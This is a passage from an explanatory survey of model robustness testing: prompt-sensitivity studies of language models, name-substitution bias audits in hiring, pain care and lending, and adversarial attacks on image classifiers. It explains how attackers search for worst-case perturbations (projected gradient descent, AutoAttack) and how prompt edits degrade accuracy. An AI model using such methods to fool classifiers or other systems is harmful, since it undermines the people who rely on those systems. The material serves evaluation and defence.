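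They also overwrote Qwen 1.5 4B's hidden state for one prompt with its state for an equivalent prompt, then let the model continue. The average difference in L fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. This confirms that the difference between prompts travels through the hidden states, though copying them would be expected to bring the outputs closer.

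Liu and Chu's account is more useful for ranking edits by their effect. They changed one, two or three words or characters at a time and measured how far the model's hidden state moved. In most cases typing errors moved it furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation or capitals, and then by synonyms. They attribute this to typing errors disrupting the tokens most, while a synonym leaves most of them unchanged. Among edits to the template, reordering many tokens had more effect than shifting a few. They contradict themselves between the main text and the appendix on whether such shifts have more effect than synonyms.

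The newer and larger models that Romanou and colleagues tested partly fit this ranking. Word-level edits harmed all eight more than paraphrases did. But putting quotation marks around the question, which leaves every word intact, harmed three of the six open models more than typing errors did.

### Changes that leave the answer alone

Sometimes a harmless change to a prompt alters the calculation behind a model's answer without changing the answer. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 50 open models by masking words in different combinations.

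They call the extra effect that a set of words has together an interaction. Their example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Let v be the log-odds of the correct answer against all other tokens. For two words, the interaction is:

v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

With invented values of 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the interaction is 1.3, which is how much the pair contributes beyond what the words contribute separately. For larger sets of words, the tester adds and subtracts the scores for every subset in the same way. All the interactions plus the score with every word masked add up to exactly the model's original score. This would be true of any function, so it doesn't show that the model works by combining words like this. But the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the scores closely.

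One test asked a model "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs". Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched the model's choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the model may have stopped accounting for the negation.

Qin and colleagues count an interaction as stable if it keeps its sign and stays between half and twice its original size. When the answer changed, fewer than 7% of the important interactions were stable. When the answer stayed the same, the share was higher, but most were still unstable, which a tester who compares only answers would miss.

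It is hard to know how much this instability matters. The largest sets of words were the least stable, but the formula could account for some of that. An interaction of four words combines 16 scores, and one of ten words combines 1,024. If a new template shifted every score by a small independent amount, the variances would add up, so the typical error would be 4 times that of a single score for four words and 32 times for ten. Large changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving the user with the same answer at much the same confidence. Across the 50 models, those with less stable interactions changed their answers more often. To work as a warning, the measure would have to identify which answers will flip under the next edit, and a correlation between models can't establish that.

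Models gave steadier answers after training on instructions, and when the prompt included a worked example. Models that use all their weights for every token were steadier than "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of them. Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series, but there were exceptions. In the figures from Romanou and colleagues, quotation marks lowered the performance of Qwen 3 8B more than twice as much as that of the 4B version.

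### Sensitivity without an answer key

Measuring sensitivity can also put an upper limit on a model's accuracy when nobody has the correct answers. If a question has one right answer and a model gives different answers to two equivalent versions, at least one of those answers is wrong. A model that does this on 20% of questions can therefore average at most 90% accuracy across the two versions. Its accuracy could be far lower, because the comparison doesn't detect cases where the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

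In *SMAB*, Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how sensitive a text classifier is to word changes. They replace one word at a time with others that a language model rates as plausible in that position, and give each word a sensitivity score between 0 and 1 for how readily replacing it flips the label. They sort the scores into ten bins to profile the classifier on a whole dataset, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the profile for another language is from the English one.

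The further a language's profile was from English, the less accurate the classifier tended to be. For detecting hate speech in eight languages, the correlation was −0.75. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was −0.91, but across only five languages, apparently including English compared with itself. Both classifiers, mBERT and mDeBERTa, are several years old and much simpler than a chatbot. The replacements can also change the meaning of a text. Changing "good" to "awful" should flip a label, so these scores measure more than fragility. The method can give a rough warning that a classifier that works in English will do worse in, say, Hindi.

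In Romanou and colleagues' results for eight newer models that answer prompts, sensitivity to edits could identify the one weak model but was a poor guide to how the others ranked in accuracy. The correlation between a model's original accuracy and its average loss across the four groups of edits is −0.85, but this depends almost entirely on Llama 3.1 8B, which was both the least accurate and the most fragile. Without it, the correlation is −0.30.

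### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Unstable answers could do obvious harm in medicine, but the evidence in Alkaeed (2026), *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, is thin. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models, all from before 2025, on 100 medical exam questions. The share of GPT-3.5's responses that counted as valid fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when medical terms were swapped for synonyms, and to 94.2% when the sentences were restructured. Alkaeed warns of incorrect dosages and missed findings in the abstract, but doesn't count either in the tables. Some edits also weren't harmless, such as one that replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that the problem persists in newer models. They found that DeepSeek-R1 changed about one in seven medical answers when they paraphrased a single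 sentence.

One of Alkaeed's cases shows how two different failures can look alike. The prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and asks for a diagnosis in JSON, a format that software can read, under the label "answer". With different vocabulary in the prompt, the model still gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but labelled it "My answer is". With a different sentence structure, it wrongly chose pulmonary edema.

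*Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025) argues that part of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which can treat the first kind of failure like the second. The results from Romanou and colleagues can be used to check how much rigid scoring contributes. Their prompt tells the model to put its chosen letter inside a marked tag, and their program reads only what is in the tag.

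Most of the questions have four or five options, so guessing would score 20% to 25%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the original questions and 10.7% when the questions were put in quotation marks. Even a model that had lost all its knowledge would not score that far below guessing, so the most likely explanation is that many of the responses had no readable answer. Without the worked examples, the same edit produced the largest loss in the table, 21.6 points, and left the model at about the level of guessing. Answer formatting probably caused some of that loss too.

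Similarly, typing errors, missing common words and extra spaces lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results. When the researchers analyzed the same three edits separately, leaving out questions where they could not extract an answer, the loss was 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. Scoring may not explain the whole difference between the two losses, because the main results give each exam equal weight and the second analysis seems to pool all the questions, most of which come from MMLU. Still, more lenient scoring would not remove the 2.8-point loss among readable answers. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced that loss only to 2.4 points.

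Liu and Chu's measurements have a related weakness. Some of their 12 templates end with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. Others end after the last option, where a model might begin a sentence instead. The letter's probability can then fall even if the model would still choose the same option. The switch from dogs to chickens is harder to dismiss, because the model changed options.

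On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word-level edits cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number". The scoring was strict but fair, since the programs didn't run, but the drop is weak evidence that the model couldn't solve the problems.

Whether a format failure matters depends on who or what reads the output. A doctor could understand a correct diagnosis labeled "My answer is", but a hospital's software might find nothing under "answer" and leave the field blank. Testers can separate format failures from wrong answers by reporting how many responses had a readable answer and how many of those were right.

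## Can changed inputs show that a model is biased?

A model is biased if its answers move in one direction when the tester changes only something that should not matter, such as an applicant's race. Mistakes caused by typing errors don't establish bias, because they may happen for everyone. The tester therefore has to separate how widely the answers vary from how far their average moves. Weak random noise makes the answers vary more but leaves the average roughly where it was, whereas bias shifts the average.

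### Why the flip rate can miss bias

Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 50% of runs when a case describes a man, and in 60% when the same case describes a woman. If a tester runs each version once, the probability that only the man gets the opioid is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability that only the woman does is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The flip rate, or the chance that the two answers differ, is therefore 50%. But two runs of the man's version also differ 50% of the time, so the tester can't detect the ten-point gap from the flip rate.

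Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the general rule for yes-or-no decisions. If p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of "yes" for the two versions, then:

expected flip rate = average of the two repeat-run flip rates + (p₁ − p₀)²

In the example, the repeat-run rates are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the ten-point gap adds only 0.1² = 1%.

A model's decisions can vary between runs of the same input, and this variation can easily hide a small effect from changing the input. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An audit's finding that changing the patient's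 race flipped 9% of decisions therefore means little without knowing how often the same model's decisions differ when nothing is changed.

Counting the flips in each direction solves much of the problem. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, ignores pairs whose answers match and compares the number of flips in each direction. If the attribute has no effect, the two numbers should be about equal, however unstable the model is.

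### A substitution test step by step

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) introduced the measures for scores, as opposed to yes-or-no answers, in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. They collected real online comments containing "he", "she" or a similar pronoun. In each comment, they replaced one pronoun with each name on a list in turn, changing nothing else. A classifier then scored all the versions. Starting from pronouns avoided selecting comments that already reflected what people say about particular names.

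Let f(x) be the score of the original comment and f(xₙ) its score with name n. The score sensitivity of a name is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all the comments, which measures how the name shifts scores. The score deviation is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across the names, averaged over all the comments, which measures how much scores vary from name to name.

Here is a small example with invented toxicity scores, where 0 is harmless and 1 is highly toxic:

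| Comment | With "he" | Alan | Boris | Carlos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He never answers emails" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| "He ruined the meeting" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| "He is a good coach" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Score sensitivity | | 0 | 0 | +0.06 |

Boris's scores move the most, but the changes cancel out. Carlos's score rises every time, as it would if the model were biased against that name. The score deviation of about 0.045 combines Boris's scatter with Carlos's rise. Counting labels would be even more misleading, because if a website removes every comment that scores 0.5 or more, Boris is the only name that changes a decision. To test for bias against a group, the tester uses several names for each group and compares the group averages.

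Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier on 4,000 comments, replacing pronouns with the names of controversial public figures. On the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered it by almost 0.02. Shifts this small can still change the label of a comment near the threshold. The paper roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of comments labelled toxic could change label after the replacement, though that figure reflects the spread of the scores as well as the average shift.

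Those classifiers date from 2019. *Automated Ableism* (2023) applied similar measures to terms for disability and found that these terms lowered the scores of two sentiment tools, VADER by 0.25 and TextBlob by 0.21. Recent audits of language models that make decisions instead of scoring comments have mostly found much smaller effects of race and sex.

### Audits in hiring, medicine and lending

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited how 14 models screen job applicants, using 24,024 pairs of fictitious applications for real US jobs. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Each model decided whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

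GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gave White-sounding names an advantage of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, had the largest of those gaps. It gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The published gap implies that about 2,180 of these flips favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one, so most of them cancelled out. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the original bias. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't test it, and only one of their models is from before the reversal.

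Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models 56 written cases of patients in pain. Some models ran with more than one setting, so the study tested 24 configurations, and it collected 58,080 responses in total. Each case appeared with eight patient identities (four races and two sexes), either stated outright or suggested by a name. The researchers compared the responses for each of the other identities with those for a White man in the same case.

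An early version of the cases would have hidden any bias in the models' ratings. It included the patient's own rating, such as "9/10", and two of the four models in that trial copied the number every time. The researchers removed the patient's rating before the main tests.

Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 passed the conventional threshold for significance. With so many comparisons, some will pass by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single model, all in favour of Black patients. The largest difference in pain ratings among these six was 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 10. By contrast, the share of responses that gave the White man the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations, so a patient's treatment depended far more on the choice of model than on race or sex.

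The evidence on whether to offer an opioid is weaker. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, the study could rule out gaps above 10 points in most comparisons, but in the least certain one it could rule out only gaps above about 16 points. The study could easily miss a bias as small as those Gao and colleagues found in hiring.

Results for race and sex in pain care do not cover other attributes or decisions. A study described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They also recommended advanced scans more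 often for patients with high incomes.

The best evidence on lending comes from Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They changed only the names in credit applications, job applications and emergency cases, and had the models rate, accept or rank them. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a racial difference that remained statistically significant after correction. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any they found for race.

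They also planted artificial disparities in the emergency rankings to test whether the method could detect them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

One extra test shows why the application text has to stay fixed. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the two groups had received different applications. On the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

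### Finding the features a model relies on

A substitution test starts with an attribute that the tester already suspects. Masking parts of the input in turn can help find one. Here are invented results for one job application:

| Version of the application | Probability of an interview |
|---|---|
| Complete | 70% |
| Name removed | 80% |
| Work experience removed | 30% |
| Both removed | 50% |

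Removing the work experience lowers the probability by 40 points, and removing the name raises it by 10. But the name's effect depends on what else is in the input. When the experience is already missing, removing the name raises the probability by 20 points.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which summarizes many such changes at once. LIME makes perturbed copies of an input, collects the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to them. With equal weight on the four versions in the table, the best-fitting formula is:

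probability ≈ 0.475 − 0.15 × name + 0.35 × experience

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if removed. The formula misses every value in the table by 2.5 points because it adds the two features' separate effects and leaves out their interaction. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, which would move the name's coefficient closer to −0.10, its effect on the complete application.

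An application with 20 parts has more than a million possible masked versions, so LIME samples only some of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain. The tester can repeat the procedure and check whether the same features come out as important.

A linear formula can also predict impossible probabilities, such as 110%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that fitting the formula to logits avoids this, but the coefficients then describe changes in the logits, which are harder to relate to the decision.

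In experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?*, non-experts used LIME to identify which of two classifiers would work better in the real world. Testers still mask parts of the input to current language models. But removing something can introduce a new signal, as with the black squares that made an image classifier answer "maze". If a tester removes the name from a job application, the model may be responding to the unusual absence of a name. Replacing the name with another avoids this problem, so masking is better for finding suspicious features and substitution is better for testing them.

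### What a name carries

Names may suggest social class as well as race, and a model may respond to one particular name for reasons unrelated to any group. In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated all seven other identities slightly higher than the White man when only names identified the patients. Young and Matthews used two names for the White man, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on average, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. If the study had used only one name per group, the result could have looked like a small racial bias.

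More names help with this problem, but they may all be weak signals of race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with three other cues: a stated identity, African American dialect, and earlier conversations with the same user. They used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They also had the models guess the user's race, and recorded how often the models answered "Black" when the prompt contained a cue for a Black user:

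| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Name | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

The ranges for names cover three different lists. If a model rarely associates a name with race, changing the name may have no effect even though the model would treat users openly identified as Black and White differently.

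The choice of cue could reverse the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed a clear advantage for Black users and another a clear advantage for White users. A test with one cue would have given a different direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases, though the majority isn't necessarily right. A result that reverses with the cue is poor evidence of a general racial bias. Some of the variation probably arises because dialect and earlier conversations also change the length and complexity of the prompt.

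Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting each separately, and checking what else each one changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues include controls in their test design, such as an irrelevant attribute and a rare word, to check whether any unusual change would have the same effect. Stating the patient's race avoids the ambiguity of names, but it makes the test easier for a model to recognise, so the model might answer more carefully than in ordinary use.

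### Substitutions that change the case

Some attributes should affect the answer. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that a sentiment classifier ought to score "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" differently. They argue that trends across many varied comments are still informative, even if some substitutions are unsuitable. That works if unsuitable cases are rare, but identifying them in advance is safer. Bellibatlu and colleagues do this for combinations of attribute and treatment where a difference is medically justified. Young and Matthews repeated their analysis of the first four models after removing a case of sickle cell disease, which is more common in people of African descent, and reached the same conclusions.

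A substitution can also make the rest of the record implausible. If a tester changes an applicant's sex from female to male but leaves a women's college on the CV, the model may react to the contradiction. As a remedy, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) proposes having a language model also change any features that the new attribute would plausibly affect.

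The remedy changes what the test measures. Swapping only the name shows whether the model responds to the name. If the new version also has a different income, the decision may change because of the income, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as unfair. The paper gives the language model no causal rules, so the new record depends on the language model's own assumptions about men and women, or about different races, which could bring a stereotype into the test.

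### When opposite effects cancel out

An average gap of zero may result from biases in opposite directions cancelling out. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found such opposing biases in recruitment. Models favoured non-White candidates over White ones when job adverts used inclusive language, but disadvantaged non-White candidates when the adverts used coded language about "cultural fit". An audit that averaged over both kinds of advert could find no gap. Averaging across models can also obscure bias, since a one-point gap in one of five models becomes 0.2 points if the other four have none. McNemar's test can also miss biases in opposite directions, so testers need to report results separately for each model and type of case.

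In other cases, a name changes individual decisions without favouring any group. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models from 2024 summarize the same CVs under eight names, then had two of the four score the candidates. When GPT-4o mini scored candidates from their CVs, some groups did consistently better than others. When it used only the summary's final sentence, which assessed the candidate's suitability, these differences disappeared. But the share of candidates whose scores varied by at least two points out of ten across the eight names rose from 5.4% to 14.0%.

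Nghiem and colleagues regard this as unfair even if no group is disadvantaged, because an applicant's chances should not depend on their name. But the eight scores would vary somewhat even if all eight applicants had the same name. The researchers therefore compared the final sentences from runs with different names and from repeat runs with the same name. Of the cases where changing the name altered the sentence most, 72% to 88% also varied an unusual amount between repeat runs. Much of the apparent effect of names was therefore variation that occurs even when the name stays the same.

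For the newer models in the pain study, changing the patient's identity similarly altered answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt. The median difference was half a percentage point.

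## What does stability under random noise say about a deliberate attack?

If a classifier correctly labels 300 noisy copies of a photograph, the tester learns that few random changes of that strength cause an error. But an attacker needs only one change that does, and can search for it. Stability under random noise is therefore weaker evidence that a classifier can resist an attack than it may seem, and researchers can estimate how much weaker for images.

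### Searching for the worst case

Testing adversarial robustness means searching for the worst-case perturbation, which is the most damaging change within a set size limit. Some tests limit how much any single colour value can change. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Other tests limit the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one colour value changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest not at all, the length is 0.5.

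A common way to search for an attack is projected gradient descent. The tester calculates how the classifier's scores respond to each colour value, nudges the values in the direction that most lowers the correct label's score, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. A random probe uses none of this information. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and a classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly under all four.

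RobustBench, a public leaderboard, collects these results. One of its tests uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. In the April 2026 version, an ordinary classifier labels 94.78% of the photographs correctly, but none of them when attacks can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The best classifier on the list scores 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% with one. A well-known defence from 2018 scored 44.04% under attack, so defences have improved, but no entry is more recent than 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best accuracy under attack is 42.66%.

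Robust accuracy figures are upper limits, because an attack may miss inputs that would fool the model. One classifier from 2024 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. A different attack lowered that to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Ordinary image damage lowers accuracy much less than a deliberate attack does. RobustBench also ranks classifiers on common corruptions such as fog, blur and camera noise, and in August 2025 the best accuracy on those was 92.78%. The classifier that scored 73.71% under attack was a different one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, fog alters a picture far more visibly than a change of 8/255.

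The defended classifiers mostly owe their robustness to adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier the right labels. This usually makes it worse at labelling normal images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost for 186 classifiers from the leaderboard:

| Test | Size limit | Classifiers | Average accuracy, no attack | Average robust accuracy | Average cost in normal accuracy |
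|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Length of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each classifier with an undefended one of the same design. For about half of the classifiers, Bunzel could find an undefended figure only for a related design. If we count only exact matches, the average drop ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two classifiers beat their undefended counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

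The ImageNet average includes some old models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports robust accuracies of up to 53.6% in a new test of several ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images, though the test didn't include the strongest models.

### A chosen direction and a random one

The difference between random and worst-case changes is easiest to see in a linear classifier, whose log-odds are a weighted sum of an image's colour values plus a constant. For example, a hypothetical classifier for 32×32 colour images would take 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, each with a weight of either 1 or −1.

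An attacker who knows the slopes can raise every value that has a slope of −1 by 0.01 and lower every other value by 0.01. Each change reduces the log-odds by 0.01, so together they reduce it by 30.72, which would overturn almost any label. If a tester instead chooses each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect on the log-odds is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. Both perturbations move every colour value by 0.01, so they have the same length, but the attacker's has about 55 times the effect.

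The slopes don't have to be equal for this to work. For any linear classifier with gradient g, a perturbation of length L has the most effect when it points directly along g or against it, and it then changes the log-odds by |g|L. Now let the perturbation point in a random direction, and write it as L·u, where u is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. No position in the list is special, so each square averages 1/d. The numbers are as likely to be positive as negative, so the cross terms average zero. That leaves:

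average squared change = L² × (g₁² + g₂² + …)/d = L²|g|²/d

The typical change is the square root of this, |g|L/√d, which is √d times smaller than the worst case. This agrees with the earlier calculation for weak noise, where noise of strength s typically changed the log-odds by s|g|. Such noise has a length of about s√d, and the worst perturbation of that length changes the log-odds by s√d|g|.

With two colour values, the worst direction is 1.4 times as damaging as a typical one. For a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, it is 388 times as damaging. At higher resolution, the effects of random changes cancel out more, while an attacker can still choose changes whose effects all add up.

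Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already shown a clear difference between robustness to random noise and to an attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the √d result to nonlinear classifiers. If the decision boundary (the surface where two classes have equal scores) is flat enough, random noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label.

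The noise has to travel much further to reach the boundary, so the boundary has to stay nearly flat over a large area. If it curves towards the image, noise reaches it sooner, and if it curves away, noise may never reach it. To measure the curvature, Fawzi and colleagues take each point on the boundary and find the largest ball that touches it there without crossing to the other side. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball. For a single random direction, their condition is at least as strict as this:

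curvature × distance from the image to the boundary ≤ 0.2/d

For a 32×32 colour image, the smallest ball must therefore have a radius at least 15,360 times the image's distance to the boundary. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes, so it allows sharp corners where three classes meet.

They also considered an attacker who can use only m of the d directions, chosen at random. The shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. An attacker with a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long, which may still be invisible.

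The researchers checked this on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each and letting the attacker use between 1% and 100% of the directions. On average, the perturbations were 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. The test didn't cover single random directions, where the theory allows much more variation because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. The test supports the flatness condition only indirectly. Curvature was too difficult to measure in so many dimensions, so the researchers looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundaries.

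In one example, a network called VGG-F correctly labelled a photograph of a cauliflower, but several kinds of perturbation changed its answer to "artichoke". Random noise had to be plainly visible to do this, unlike the worst-case perturbation. In another example, the network labelled an image "pineapple" after faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" were added to it.

These networks are at least ten years old. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only a few pixels, and found that it accurately predicted the behaviour of the image classifiers of the time. The 2026 leaderboard doesn't measure the ratio directly, but it lists an undefended classifier with a robust accuracy of zero, as one would expect if the ratio were still large.

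### What errors in noise imply

Random noise can still reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that if a classifier makes even occasional mistakes on noisy copies of an image, it probably also misclassifies some images very close to the original.

Suppose a linear classifier labels a photograph correctly, and the photograph is at distance D from the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single random number from a bell curve with standard deviation s, the strength of the noise. The classifier makes an error when the number is larger than D. If Φ(t) is the probability that a number from the standard bell curve falls below t, then:

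error rate = Φ(−D/s)

Reversing the formula gives the distance to the nearest error:

D = −s·Φ⁻¹(error rate)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so with noise of strength 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The formula doesn't include the number of colour values, but the length of the noise depends on it. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 colour values, so noise of strength 0.1 has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39. If 1% of random perturbations of that length cause an error, an attacker can cause one with a perturbation about 167 times shorter. A length of 0.23 corresponds to changing about 3,500 of those values by a single brightness step.

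Reducing the error rate moves the nearest error away only slowly. This table uses the same noise strength. Its last column gives the number of error-free probes needed to rule out a higher error rate, by the earlier 95% rule:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | About 30 |
| 1% | 0.23 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | About 3 million |

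Cutting the error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance from the image to the nearest error. Even for a linear classifier, it therefore takes many random probes to show that an image is far from an error.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise strength at which the classifier made errors 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest misclassified input. Most images were close to the linear prediction. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained classifier, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

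In one example, researchers added noise of strength 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. So the formula gives a reasonable idea of the scale, but an image can be much closer to an error than the formula predicts.

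Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for every classifier, linear or not. It comes from a theorem in geometry called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the error rate in noise is below 50%, then:

median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ −s·Φ⁻¹(error rate)

The two sides are equal if the errors fill all the space beyond a flat boundary. For any other arrangement with the same error rate, the typical noisy copy is at least as close to an error.

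The theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy is from an error, but not how far the original image is from one. Suppose a classifier makes errors only outside a huge sphere centred on a 224×224 photograph. With noise of strength 0.1, almost all the noisy copies lie at a distance very close to 39 from the centre. If the sphere is just large enough for 1% of them to fall outside, a typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.23, while the original photograph is about 39 from one. Real classifiers don't seem to behave like this, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments, because the theorem allows such a classifier.

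A low error rate under noise raises the theorem's upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but it doesn't set a lower limit. A classifier could have a region of errors right beside the original image that is so small that random noise would practically never land in it. An attacker following the gradient might still find it in a few steps. So a noise probe can give evidence that a classifier is vulnerable, but it can't show that the classifier is safe.

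Testing a model with random noise is an easy way to check claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. These defences had hidden the gradients that attacks rely on without removing the errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test could have raised doubts about them earlier.

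However, the two kinds of robustness don't always improve together. Adversarial training made a classifier of handwritten digits more robust to small attacks but didn't improve its performance in noise. It made a CIFAR-10 classifier more accurate in noise, but that classifier's accuracy on images with very low contrast was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary version.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

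The measurements from a noise probe can certify a new classifier built from an ordinary one, but not the ordinary one itself. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build this new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the base classifier would give most often to noisy copies of it. This method, randomized smoothing, comes with a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated length can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

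Let p be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of a photograph "gazelle". If p is above 50%, the certified length, or radius, is:

R = s·Φ⁻¹(p)

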